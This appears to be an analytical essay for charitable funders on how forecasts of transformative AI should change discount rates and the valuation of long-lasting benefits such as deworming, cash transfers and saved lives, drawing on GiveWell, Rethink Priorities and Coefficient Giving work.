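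Small changes in wording also change the forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about two similar-sounding milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds to high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and to full automation by 2116. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that researchers who are optimistic about their field are over-represented. It also notes that the median for high-level machine intelligence had been 2060 only a year before the 2023 survey.

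Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives a similar warning about its own attempt to combine timelines, because the reports it draws on don't all define AGI or TAI the same way. A funder who still wants to combine two forecasts should average the probabilities, not the shares. Giving equal weight to the October Metaculus forecast and the expert panel produces an expected value of 11.3 units and a share of 64%, while the simple average of their shares is 53%. The combined share is higher because the panel's timeline supplies about three-quarters of the value, so its share counts for more.

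### When the forecasts move

Between June and October 2026, the Metaculus median moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The constant stream's expected value fell by a quarter, from 7.7 units to 5.8, while its share fell only from 36% to 30%.

Forecast timelines have continued to shorten. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many people revising their timelines after a report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He thinks there is a somewhat less than 50% chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, and warns that some people are overreacting. He adds that companies or governments might agree to slow development, which would lengthen timelines again.

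News that TAI may arrive very soon mostly lowers the programme's expected value and barely changes the late-AI share. Suppose a funder moves half of their probability to TAI arriving in the next twelve months and spreads the other half as in the baseline. Expected value drops from 11.1 units to 5.8, but the share only falls from 51% to 49%. The programme is worth almost nothing if TAI arrives that soon, so those worlds add very little to the total, and late worlds still supply about half of it.

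There is also some reason to think the expert panel's dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as Todd says he did himself. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

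Eighteen months of faster progress is good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive this century. So suppose the panel's conditional dates are all twice as far away as they should be, making the conditional median 12 years from now instead of 24, but the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 is right. The stream's expected value then falls from 16.9 units to 13.0, and the late-AI share falls from 75% to 56%. The 20% chance alone accounts for 38% of the 13.0 units. If the true chance is zero, the share drops to 29%, about the same as on the Metaculus timeline.

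## Discount rates and the chance that AI arrives

The calculations so far have added a 4% discount rate to a 5% yearly chance of AI arriving, which is correct only if the 4% includes no allowance for AI. The discount rates that charities use combine several reasons for giving later benefits less weight, often including the chance that some upheaval will prevent those benefits.

### What goes into a discount rate

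Economists often start from a formula that Frank Ramsey derived in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

g is the yearly growth in people's consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. A dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income if η is 1, and about a third as much if η is 1.59. δ covers every other reason to value a later benefit less, such as impatience or the risk that the benefit never arrives.

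In an internal document, GiveWell (2020) reached 4% by listing its reasons and adding them up:

- 1.7% for rising consumption, because people will be richer later and extra income will matter less to them
- 0.9% for side benefits of having money sooner that probably compound, such as lower stress and better nutrition
- 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that something unforeseen stops the benefits from arriving

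It also considered the impatience of donors and of the people they help, and set both to zero. Joshi, who reviewed the rate in 2022 for the charity analysts SoGive, called this method clear and simple but pointed out that it isn't the standard one.

GiveWell's 1.7% is well below the 4.8% that Ramsey's ηg gives with η at 1.59 and growth at 3%, mainly because GiveWell counts income gains as percentages, not dollars. A 10% gain on a bigger income is more dollars, which offsets part of the fall in what each dollar is worth. The right term is therefore (η − 1)g, or about 1.8%. Kudymowa and Hu derived this formula in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned from Rethink Priorities in 2023, and traced the remaining gap to a small spreadsheet error. They also raised the growth forecast to 3.3%, which brought the total discount rate to 4.3%.

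Their more serious complaint is about η. GiveWell's models treat every doubling of income as equally valuable, which holds only if η is 1, but its discount rate uses 1.59. Using 1 throughout would remove the term for rising consumption and lower the rate to 2.3%. The basis for the 0.9% term is no firmer. James Snowden, who led GiveWell's work on the rate, told them that this term was originally 1.9% and that he had wanted to cut it to zero after seeing how the gains from cash transfers faded. His colleague Caitlin McGugan argued for keeping some of it, and they settled on about half.

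In January 2026 The Unjournal, which organises public expert reviews of research, published three evaluations of the Rethink review. The evaluator in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief)* (2026) favoured moving from 4% to 4.3% while noting enormous uncertainty about the parameters. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2* (2026), the evaluator called both rates reasonable and the choice between them pointless, because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 points anyway. The late-AI share bears this out. At 4.3% the baseline stream is worth 3% less than at 4%, and its share is still 51%. (The evaluators still took 4% as GiveWell's rate, so the 2020 figure seems to have lasted.)

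Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report a more important criticism, that a 4% discount rate on percentage gains in income is equivalent to a rate of over 7% on gains in dollars. Ramsey's 4.8% plus 0.9% and 1.4% gives 7.1%. Anyone comparing GiveWell's figures with those of an organisation that discounts dollars has to allow for this difference.

The late-AI share is the same whether gains are measured in dollars or as a percentage of income, as long as the discount rate matches the unit. If a worker always earns 10% more than she otherwise would, her gain grows by 3% a year in dollars, and discounting that growing stream at 7% gives the same answer as discounting a flat 10% at 4%. Applying 7% to the flat percentage would be a mistake and would lower the share from 51% to 46%.

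### How the rate moves the share

The table keeps the 5% hazard rate, the 25-year cutoff and the constant stream, and changes only the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Average value if TAI is late | Average value if TAI is early | Late-AI share | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 10.0 | 64% | 0% |
| 2% | 28.3 | 8.6 | 57% | 29% |
| 4% | 19.9 | 7.6 | 51% | 44% |
| 7% | 13.3 | 6.4 | 46% | 58% |
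| 10% | 9.7 | 5.4 | 42% | 67% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 36% | 80% |

Late worlds are worth more than early ones only because the benefits last longer, and a higher discount rate reduces the value of those extra years. At 0%, the average late world is worth four and a half times as much as the average early one. At 20%, it is worth 1.4 times as much, since most of the value comes in the first few years, which people receive in nearly every world. If the rate rose without limit, all worlds would be worth the same, and the share of expected value from late worlds would fall to 29%, the probability that TAI is late.

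The share of value retained, by contrast, rises with the discount rate. It is zero in the first row because an undiscounted stream that never stopped would be worth an infinite amount. A funder who already discounts at 10% loses a third of the programme's value to the AI timeline, while one who discounts at 2% loses 71%. AI timelines therefore matter most to people who give the most weight to the future.

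### Delaney's case for a higher rate

Delaney's 2022 post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, criticized the 1.4% that GiveWell allows for all kinds of upheaval combined. He assumed a constant yearly chance of TAI and derived it from two forecasts. Ajeya Cotra had recently estimated a 50% chance of TAI by 2040, which was 18 years away, and (1 − x)^18 = 0.5 gives a yearly chance of 3.8%. An AI Impacts survey of 738 experts had a median forecast of 2059, which gives 1.9%, though its milestone was high-level machine intelligence, not TAI. Both figures are higher than GiveWell's 1.4%.

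After adjusting for overlap with the 1.4%, he got overall rates of about 7% on Cotra's timeline and 5% on the survey's. Raising GiveWell's rate to 7% cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 45–46%, while a 5% rate cut it by 19%. Deworming is unusually sensitive to the discount rate because so much of its estimated value comes from earnings decades later.

He called the method naive, and said a proper model would drop the constant rate and track the survival probability, which is the chance that the world has not yet seen a major change by each year. He didn't insist on short timelines, but if GiveWell had considered the matter and expected TAI late, he wanted it to say so.

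One reader replied that even if TAI didn't cause extinction, it might take years to reach the poorest countries, so its arrival date is too early to cut off the benefits. Delaney agreed that this weakened his conclusion, and said he had been picturing a world that moves quickly to collapse or to growth of 20% a year or more. Another reader doubted the lag would be long enough to matter much, unless people meant different things by "transformative" or were very pessimistic about certain scientific problems.

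If the baseline stream stops ten years after TAI arrives instead of immediately, its expected value rises from 11.1 units to 15.7, and retained value rises from 44% to 63%. Lowering the hazard rate from 5% to 2.4% would have about the same effect. The late-AI share falls to 39%, because worlds where TAI arrives early gain most from the extra years.

The first reader also thought that charities that save lives should be discounted only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. GiveWell's practice was already close to this. Its 2020 document applied no discount to deaths averted, and Kudymowa and Hu describe GiveWell as discounting health benefits by the 1.4% alone. Delaney's argument therefore applies mainly to income gains.

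Both of his forecasts are out of date. Counted from 2026, the medians in the last section imply yearly chances of 3.2% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2.3% for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and about 16% for Metaculus in October. With only 14 years remaining, even Cotra's 2040 forecast, if left unchanged, now implies 4.8%, almost exactly the baseline.

His conversion works badly for the last of the new forecasts. A constant hazard fitted to the Metaculus median values the stream at 4.8 units, not far below the 5.8 from the fuller fit in the previous section. But it puts the late-AI share at 5% instead of 30%, because a constant 16% hazard implies almost no chance that TAI takes more than 25 years, while the Metaculus forecasters think there is some chance.

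### Counting AI twice

GiveWell's examples of temporal uncertainty are "major changes in economic structure, catastrophe, or political instability". TAI is a major change in economic structure almost by definition, so adding an AI hazard to GiveWell's 4% discount rate may count part of the same risk twice.

The correction is to take out whatever part of the 1.4% stood for AI and then add the full hazard. GiveWell doesn't give a breakdown, so the most anyone can do is set bounds. With the baseline hazard they are:

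| Part of the 1.4% that stood for AI | Discount rate without AI | Rate with the 5% hazard | Expected value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 9.0% | 11.1 | 51% |
| 0.8 points | 3.2% | 8.2% | 12.2 | 53% |
| All of it | 2.6% | 7.6% | 13.2 | 55% |

Delaney saw the problem and subtracted the whole 1.4% from his 3.8%, which left 2.4%. He rounded that up to 3% to cover other dangers such as pandemics or a world war. The result, 7%, leaves 0.6 points for everything except AI, as in the middle row. This seems to fit poorly with his assumption that much of the 1.4% was there for reasons other than AI, since 0.6 is less than half of it.

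Double counting could move his 45% cut to deworming by up to seven points in either direction. If none of the 1.4% stood for AI, his rate should have been 7.8% and the cut 52%. If all of it did, the rate should have been 6.4% and the cut 38%, so the original estimate would still be too high.

Suppose a funder wants to mark down an existing estimate that used a 4% discount rate, and that all of the 1.4% in that rate stood for AI. The estimate, 25 units, already includes some allowance for TAI, so the right multiplier is 13.2 / 25, or 53%, rather than the 44% that comes from adding the hazard on top of the 4%. Retained value, however, compares the programme with a world in which TAI never arrives. There the rate would be 2.6% and the stream would be worth 38.5 units, so the programme retains only 34%.

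Analysts can also count AI twice through growth. If TAI makes people in poor countries much richer, extra income will matter less to them, and the Ramsey formula accounts for this with a higher growth rate, g. With growth of 20% a year, GiveWell's term for rising consumption would be nearly 12%. An analyst who already stops counting benefits when TAI arrives should leave AI-driven growth out of the growth forecast.

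Kudymowa and Hu tentatively kept the 1.4% allowance, with low confidence and after spending little time on it, because it was roughly in line with other estimates, which range from about 0.1% to 2.3%. Open Philanthropy's global health team generally used 0.225% for horizons beyond 25 years, based on Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of human extinction. SoGive's 2.3% is the sum of separate allowances for nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics, AI and other risks.

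Agreement with the lower figures gives little reassurance. Many things short of extinction would also end a programme's benefits, so an extinction rate is a minimum for the category GiveWell describes. A 1.4% yearly risk also implies only a 30% chance of any major upheaval in the next 25 years. The expert panel, which has the latest dates of any forecast in the previous section, gives about a 42% chance to AGI alone in that time. These estimates are consistent only if AGI could arrive and leave the benefits of a deworming programme mostly intact, or take many years to affect them.

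### When the rate itself is uncertain

In a companion post, Delaney argued that GiveWell should use a probability distribution over discount rates instead of a single 4%. The argument relies on a mathematical result that the economist Martin Weitzman popularized in 1998.

Suppose a funder thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. Both are plausible for GiveWell, whose rate would be 2.3% with η at 1. McGugan preferred 6%, though she considered 4% reasonable. A benefit 100 years away is worth 13.5% of its face value at 2%, and 0.25% at 6%. The average is 6.9%, nearly four times the 1.8% that a flat 4% would give. A single rate of 2.7% would give the same value.

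For a benefit ten years away, averaging the 2% and 6% cases leaves 68% of its value, against 67% at a flat 4%, so uncertainty about the rate barely matters. Over longer periods, the 2% case makes up more and more of the average, so the effective discount rate falls towards the lowest rate that the funder considers possible.

If TAI never arrived, this would raise the value of the constant stream by a third, from 25 units to 33.3. With the baseline hazard, it raises expected value by only 5%, from 11.1 units to 11.7, and the share from 51% to 53%. The effect is smaller because uncertainty about the rate matters mainly in the distant years, which TAI is likely to cut off.

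The same mathematics applies to the hazard rate, where the effect is much larger. If someone gives even odds to hazard rates of 1% and 9%, the average is 5%, as in the baseline, but the chance that TAI takes more than 25 years rises from 29% to 44%. The stream is worth 13.8 units, and the late-AI share rises to 72%. The median arrival date also moves from 14 years away to about 19, so the timeline is later than the baseline as well as less certain. Treating "about 5% a year, but I'm really not sure" as a flat 5% therefore understates the late-AI share.

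All of this assumes that the discount rate is unknown but constant. If it instead jumped at random between 2% and 6% every year, the highs and lows would mostly cancel, and the effective rate would be 3.98% over any time horizon.

GiveWell's reviewers have made little use of the argument. SoGive lowered its recommended rate by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.8%, to account for uncertainty about the rate itself. When Delaney asked why Rethink Priorities' review hadn't mentioned his post, one of its authors replied in the comments on the review's summary that his points were valid but outside the scope agreed with GiveWell.

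### A flat discount for AI

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, pools donations and splits them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It uses a model that scores each fund under 14 sets of moral and empirical assumptions. When asked in the comments how the model allowed for AI, Rethink Priorities said it cut the cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by a flat 40%, to cover both extinction and the possibility that AI makes the work pointless. The figure came from informally asking several people, including some at AI labs, and from a staff member's own judgement.

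A flat 40% cut is the same as saying that every benefit has a 60% chance of arriving. In the baseline the survival probability is 60% about ten years from now, so the cut is right for a benefit that arrives then. It is too harsh on earlier benefits and too lenient on later ones. The fund's model already divides the future into periods, which makes the comparison easy. These are the cuts that a 5% hazard rate implies for benefits spread evenly across each of the first four periods:

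| Years from now | Cut implied by the 5% hazard rate | Flat cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 5 to 10 | 31% | 40% |
| 10 to 20 | 52% | 40% |
| 20 to 100 | 91% | 40% |

For a constant stream that lasts 29 years and is discounted at 4%, the errors cancel and the overall cut is 40%. A 40% cut is therefore a fair guess for a typical slow programme on a medium timeline. It is a poor guide for choosing between a slow programme and a fast one, because it reduces both by the same proportion. It takes the first section's childhood programme from 10 units to 6 and its cash transfer from 3 to 1.8, so the childhood programme still looks more than three times as good. Under the two-world timeline they were worth 4.4 and 3 units, which made the childhood programme about 1.5 times as good.

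A commenter, Chris, doubted that the fund should give 46% to ordinary animal welfare work in view of AI progress. Rethink Priorities replied that the cut hardly affects the split. Raising it to 90% sends only a little more money to AI work, because attitudes to risk and diminishing returns also shape the allocation, and it reduces the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities added that donating to a fund doesn't commit the money to today's programmes, and that a well-run fund will change what it pays for as AI changes the world. This is a good reason to discount a fund less than any single programme it supports. Chris partly agreed, but suspected that organisations change much less readily than that.

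The 40% combines a lower chance of any effect with a smaller effect. The staff member who chose it thought that separating the two, and allowing for when each occurs, mattered more than the exact value. The fund has since made part of this change. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective, and models extinction separately. That removes one source of double counting, as long as the multipliers exclude extinction.

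A single multiplier per fund still ignores when benefits arrive, and a global health fund may support both bed nets and programmes whose benefits take decades. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the effect of AI is also a fixed input across worldviews, so the fund's 14 worldviews can disagree about the moral weight of a chicken but not about when TAI will arrive. The model already lets each worldview set a factor for each period to reflect the chance that a programme's effects fade. Multiplying those factors by the survival probability would account for the timeline and let worldviews with different timelines reach different allocations.

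## What benefits are worth after AI arrives

In nearly every calculation so far, a programme's benefits end on the day TAI arrives. But a woman who was treated for worms as a child doesn't lose her schooling or her health that day. Whether they still do her any good depends on how AI changes the place where she lives.

### Adding the years after arrival

The conditional value needs a second term:

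V(T) = benefits before T + k × benefits after T

k = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario) × (fraction of later benefits that still count in it)

Benefits before and after TAI arrives are both discounted, and k is the fraction of their value that the later benefits keep. A k of 0 is the old assumption that the later benefits are worth nothing, and a k of 1 means TAI makes no difference to the programme. The value of k can also be above 1 if TAI makes the later benefits more valuable.

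In the baseline, the benefits before TAI arrives are worth 11.1 units on average and those after it arrives are worth 13.9. Together they equal the 25 units that the benefits would be worth in a world without TAI.

| Kept fraction (k) | Expected value | Retained value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 | 44% | 51% |
| 25% | 14.6 | 58% | 42% |
| 50% | 18.1 | 72% | 36% |
| 100% | 25.0 | 100% | 29% |
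| 200% | 38.9 | 156% | 22% |

The share falls because 12.4 of the 13.9 units of added value are in worlds where TAI arrives within 25 years. Discounting leaves little to add after a later arrival. A funder estimating k should therefore focus on what happens if TAI arrives in the next ten or fifteen years, and can mostly ignore what happens if it arrives in 2070.

The simplest scenario is a catastrophe that kills everyone. It ends the benefits of higher incomes, saved lives and prevented illnesses, so k is zero for all three. The years of income and health that people enjoyed beforehand still count.

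### Why growth alone doesn't erase an income gain

If AI makes everyone much richer within a few years, including people in the poorest countries, a small rise in earnings would seem to matter less. In the comments on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, MichaelStJules guessed that income gains would probably be worth less if the people GiveWell's charities help also benefit from transformative AI.

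That depends on how the riches reach them. Many funders assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10% raise does the same good for a poor person as for a rich one. Take a worker who earns $1,000 a year, or $1,100 thanks to a childhood programme:

| What AI does | Income without the programme | Income with it | Gain in log income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $1,100 | 0.095 |
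| Multiplies wages by five | $5,000 | $5,500 | 0.095 |
| Leaves wages alone, and everyone receives $4,000 | $5,000 | $5,100 | 0.020 |
| Takes over the job, and everyone receives $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 0 |

If growth multiplies wages, the gain from a programme that raises a worker's productivity stays the same. If everyone receives a flat payment, the gain falls by about four-fifths because wages become a small part of income. If a machine takes her job, the gain disappears because nobody pays for her extra productivity.

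Under logarithmic utility, the same percentage gain adds the same welfare at every income. GiveWell's discount rate uses an η of 1.59 in the Ramsey formula, rather than the logarithmic value of 1, so extra money loses value faster as people get richer. Under that assumption, someone five times richer gets only 39% as much welfare from the same percentage gain.

Preventing an illness loses most of its later value if AI brings shared abundance, because a cheap cure would have ended the illness anyway. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, describes one possible future as a "compressed 21st century" in which AI fits decades of biological progress into a few years. The bottleneck would then be approving the treatments and getting them to poor people. Preventing damage that no later cure could undo, such as stunted growth, would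 keep more of its value.

### Saved lives and longer lifespans

MichaelStJules suggested that a saved life may be worth more if AI lengthens or improves it. He considered whether TAI might have saved the same person anyway, but thought this unlikely because GiveWell's recommended donations tend to do their good within a couple of years. Delaney agreed that a best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today should perhaps be over 100 years, and maybe far more.

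Nardo takes the argument much further, comparing spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria with giving $1,000 to each of five families in Kenya. Nardo assumes that superintelligence, if it comes, will arrive in 50 years, stretch lives to 1,000 years and make each year a thousand times better, and measures how well a life goes by the logarithm of its total welfare. Saving the child is worth 2.77 without superintelligence and 12.15 with it. The cash is worth 6.93 without it and almost nothing with it, so saving the child is better once the chance of superintelligence passes about 26%. Nardo says the inputs are made up.

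The value of cash collapses because the calculation takes the logarithm of a whole lifetime's welfare. In the example, the families' fifty years of doubled welfare before superintelligence arrives count for almost nothing because the centuries that follow are so good. If a funder adds up welfare year by year instead, as Coefficient Giving does, those fifty years keep their full value. The rise in the value of the saved life doesn't depend on this choice.

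How much these benefits are worth depends on ethics. Some readers objected that people in a world this rich could create as many happy people as they liked, so saving one child might add little to the total. Nardo answered that benefiting children who are already alive matters, whether or not others could replace them. One reader expected superintelligence to kill most people. Anyone who shares that view also has to weigh a small chance of a very long life against a large chance of a short one.

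### A ten-year lag

AI could also transform rich countries long before it changes much in a village in Malawi. In the forum discussion *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, the person who asked the question said they would be much less excited about deworming if AI went well. A commenter replied that the date that matters is when AI changes the lives of the people a programme helps, and that past technological revolutions took a long time to do so. The commenter added that estimates for economic programmes are presumably already based on fairly high growth, so a boom thirty years away might change them only modestly.

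Suppose, then, that benefits continue in full for ten years after TAI arrives and stop after that. The conditional value becomes

V(T) = (1 − e^(−0.04(T + 10))) / 0.04

An arrival in year 5 now leaves the constant stream worth 11.3 units instead of 4.5. An arrival in year 40 leaves it worth 21.6 instead of 20.0. With discount rate r, hazard rate h and a lag of D years, the average over all arrival dates is

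Expected value = (1/r) × (1 − (h / (r + h)) × e^(−rD))

With a ten-year lag, the baseline expected value is 25 × (1 − 0.556 × 0.670) = 15.7 units, as in the last section. This is 41% more than the 11.1 units without a lag. Worlds where AI arrives early gain 4.1 units and worlds where it arrives late gain 0.5, so the late-AI share falls from 51% to 39%. A kept fraction of 33% gives the same expected value.

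| Lag | Expected value | Late-AI share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 51% |
| 5 years | 13.6 | 44% |
| 10 years | 15.7 | 39% |
| 20 years | 18.8 | 35% |

In this table, "late" still means that TAI first arrives anywhere in the world more than 25 years from now. A funder might instead care whether AI takes more than 25 years to reach the village. With a ten-year lag, that happens if TAI arrives after year 15, which has a 47% chance, and those worlds supply 60% of the value. An estimate that allows for a lag should specify whether the cutoff refers to TAI's first arrival or its arrival in the village.

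### Latham-Proença's model of catch-up growth

The most detailed case for a lag of about ten years comes from Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving to speed up growth in poor countries. He published his model in Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (August 2026), with the mathematics in a separate note.

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Firms give a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output is

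Y = (K / f)^f × (AL / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is machines and other capital, L is workers and A is their productivity. Capital can be piled up and workers can't, so the tasks that still need people hold growth back. As machines get cheaper, f rises and this bottleneck eases. In the central scenario f follows an S-shaped curve in rich countries and reaches 100% after 15 years. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, allows a few years for AI research and software-heavy industries and roughly another decade for power stations, factories, logistics and regulation. He says he holds the 15 years loosely.

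By the end of that period, growth in rich countries has risen from 2% a year to 18%. He takes the 18% from simulations that Korinek and Suh published in 2024, in which machines produce half their own value in output each year. Subtracting 4 points for impatience and 10 for depreciation from that 50% leaves 36%, and people's preference for steady consumption halves that to 18%. He calls the 18% a published benchmark for full automation, not an estimate or a precise forecast. If machines take over only half of the tasks people do now, growth in the model reaches 7.7%.

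Poor countries follow the same curve some years behind, partly because their wages are lower. In one example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle but loses $48,000 if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe. Borrowing also costs more in poor countries, and power and skilled managers are scarcer. The lag is the time that machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of a country's cost disadvantage. With a tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time, the lag is 3 × 3.3, or about ten years.

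He checks this against Comin and Mestieri's estimates of how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. The slowest adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. Countries outside the West then used new technologies, on average, less than half as intensively as Western countries. He adds a few years for this, which brings the lag to ten years. He also takes lags of 15 and 20 years seriously.

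The fivefold gap in the post compares the same poor countries adopting AI straight away and adopting it ten years late. The lag lowers log income by the growth boost multiplied by the years of delay. A boost of 16 percentage points for ten years makes a difference of 1.6 in log income, and e^1.6 is 4.95. Under the central settings, average income starts at $4,200 and after 25 years is about $22,000 with the lag and $108,000 without it. If AI had never raised growth, it would be about $8,000, so even the late adopters end up far richer.

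Latham-Proença estimates that the welfare lost to the lag is equivalent to 1.86 billion lives among the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Shortening the lag by a year would be worth the equivalent of 115 million lives. He calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet". The loss is 60% smaller if takeoff lasts 30 years instead of 15.

His model can also be applied to a programme that raises wages, though he doesn't do this. In the model, AI doesn't affect the poor country's economy for the first ten years after the takeoff begins, so the programme's benefits continue in full. Machines then take over half of the tasks people used to do by about year 17 and all of them by year 25. If the wage gain shrinks in proportion to the tasks left to people, the kept fraction is about 50%. The constant stream is then worth 18.0 units, and its late-AI share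 is 36%.

### Objections to the model

The first objection Latham-Proença lists is that AI may not raise growth much. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) cites work by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only about 4% higher by 2040 because production bottlenecks limit growth. Latham-Proença replies that believers in AI have had a better track record than sceptics over the past five years. But that record is about what AI can do, and economists mainly doubt that new abilities will quickly turn into output. For the late-AI share, a world where AI barely raises output is one where TAI hasn't arrived. It belongs in the timeline distribution, so including it in the kept fraction as well would count it twice.

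Another objection is that 18% growth is far too high even for a takeoff. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, AI experts expect growth of about 5% in 2050. He answers that those experts aren't assuming full automation, and that other recent work by economists allows growth to accelerate without limit once machines can build machines and do research. He accepts that his main point would matter much less if AI automated only office work, because poor countries could then specialise in physical work.

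Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the ten-year lag was too short. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, and many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity. Latham-Proença agrees that assuming every country catches up is probably too optimistic, and says a lower ceiling for poor countries would strengthen his case. A lower ceiling would also raise the kept fraction for an earnings programme such as deworming, and so its estimated cost-effectiveness, because machines would never take over some of the jobs.

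The remaining objections come from people who expect AI to spread quickly. AI could replace scarce experts, such as the chemical engineers that a plant in Nigeria can't hire. Richer countries might also buy more from poorer ones, or regulate AI so heavily that poorer ones catch up. He thinks all of these could help but doubts they would outweigh the barriers. On trade, he replies that automated factories in rich countries would compete with poor countries' manufacturing, leaving mainly minerals, energy and tourism as exports.

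He is less sure what happens after the 25 years. The gap might stay at fivefold, or it might close because the AI boost fades or poor countries start to grow faster than rich ones. He sets aside runaway growth as too hard to think about. If a poor country did catch up quickly, the result would be much like the shared-abundance scenario, but later.

### When labour loses its value

The model's central scenario ends in full automation, which is the worst case for income gains that come from being a more productive worker. Average income can be very high while a family with only its labour to sell gets little of it. In that case, a programme that raises earning power has a kept fraction near zero.

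The lag protects workers less than it seems to, because they can lose their jobs to machines on another continent. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) describes how this could happen. Poor countries have usually grown richer by moving farm workers into export factories, where cheap labour gave them an advantage. If machines make production just as cheap in rich countries, companies have less reason to move it. AI also threatens call centres, data entry and basic coding, which some economists had hoped would be a second route. For some years at least, a farmer who grows food for her own village is much safer than a garment worker.

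Rethink Priorities adds that rulers have often invested in schools and health because they needed a productive workforce, and that automation weakens this reason. Most of these arguments are about risks, and the evidence for some is thin. The same essay also gives a reason for hope about health. AI could speed up drugs and diagnostics for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, though these would still need clinics, supply chains and trained staff.

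A prevented illness should keep most or all of its value in this scenario, because a family without wages can't easily pay for treatment and cures may be slow to arrive. A saved life also keeps most of its value, though the person may be poorer. An income gain can keep its value if it is held as property. In his reply to ScienceMon, Maresca worried that wealth after AGI could depend mostly on wealth before it. If that happens, land or savings that a family builds up before TAI could be worth more afterward, even as the value of schooling collapses.

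### Combining the scenarios

The table below gives an invented probability for each scenario and an invented fraction of each kind of benefit that survives in it. The 33% entries are for benefits that last ten years after AI arrives. The 20% entry for an income gain under shared abundance matches the example of the worker who keeps her wages and receives a flat payment.

| Scenario | Probability | Income gain | Saved life | Prevented illness |
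|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid shared abundance | 20% | 20% | 200% | 10% |
| Slow spread to poor countries | 50% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Labour loses its value | 20% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| **Kept fraction (k)** | | 20% | 105% | 38% |
| **Expected value of the constant stream** | | 14.0 | 25.7 | 16.5 |
| **Late-AI share** | | 43% | 28% | 38% |

The three columns use the same stream of benefits and differ only in what survives TAI. A saved life is worth slightly more than it would be if TAI never came. The share of its expected value that comes from worlds where TAI arrives late is just below the 29% probability of those worlds.

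The saved-life column depends heavily on how valuable shared abundance makes later years. If it made them twenty times as valuable instead of twice, the stream would be worth 75.7 units and the share would fall to 17%. The income column is steadier. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow spread to lost labour value lowers its kept fraction from 20% to 14% and raises its share from 43% to 45%.

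The probabilities can also differ by arrival date. A funder who thinks early TAI is more likely to be catastrophic should use a lower k for worlds where it arrives early, which would raise the share back towards 51%.

### Coefficient Giving's call for research

Few funders have worked through this kind of adjustment. On 19 June, Deena Mousa (2026), a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, announced the funder's call for proposals to prepare for a world that AI has changed drastically. Mousa said that global health philanthropy had historically assumed "relative continuity with the past". Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million and took applications until 21 August. It excluded projects that only use AI as a tool in health or education, and work focused on extinction.

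One of the example projects, with a budget under $100,000, would study how cost-effectiveness analyses should change if TAI arrives. The research might show that funders should weigh health very differently against income, or that they should shift money from areas AI will speed up to the bottlenecks that remain. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published any grants or findings from the call yet. Latham-Proença's model came out while applications were open, but it is his own work, and it estimates the value of speeding up growth without revising how the funder values health.

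Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, valued a year of healthy life at 2 units of log income, or $100,000, after doubling the weight on health in low-income settings. On the invented figures above, once TAI is taken into account, a stream of prevented illness is worth 16.5 / 14.0, or about 1.2 times as much as an equal stream of income gains, and a stream of saved years of life is worth 1.8 times as much. The weight of 2 would rise to about 2.4 for illness and 3.7 for saved lives.

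Those new weights apply only to benefits spread over decades. For benefits in the next year or two, TAI barely changes the comparison, and the weight should stay close to 2. Coey (2026) gives a separate reason why the weight might rise in the long run. If AI made much longer lives possible but expensive, people would spend a larger share of their income on health, which suggests that they would value an extra year of life more relative to other things money can buy.

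## Child development and deworming

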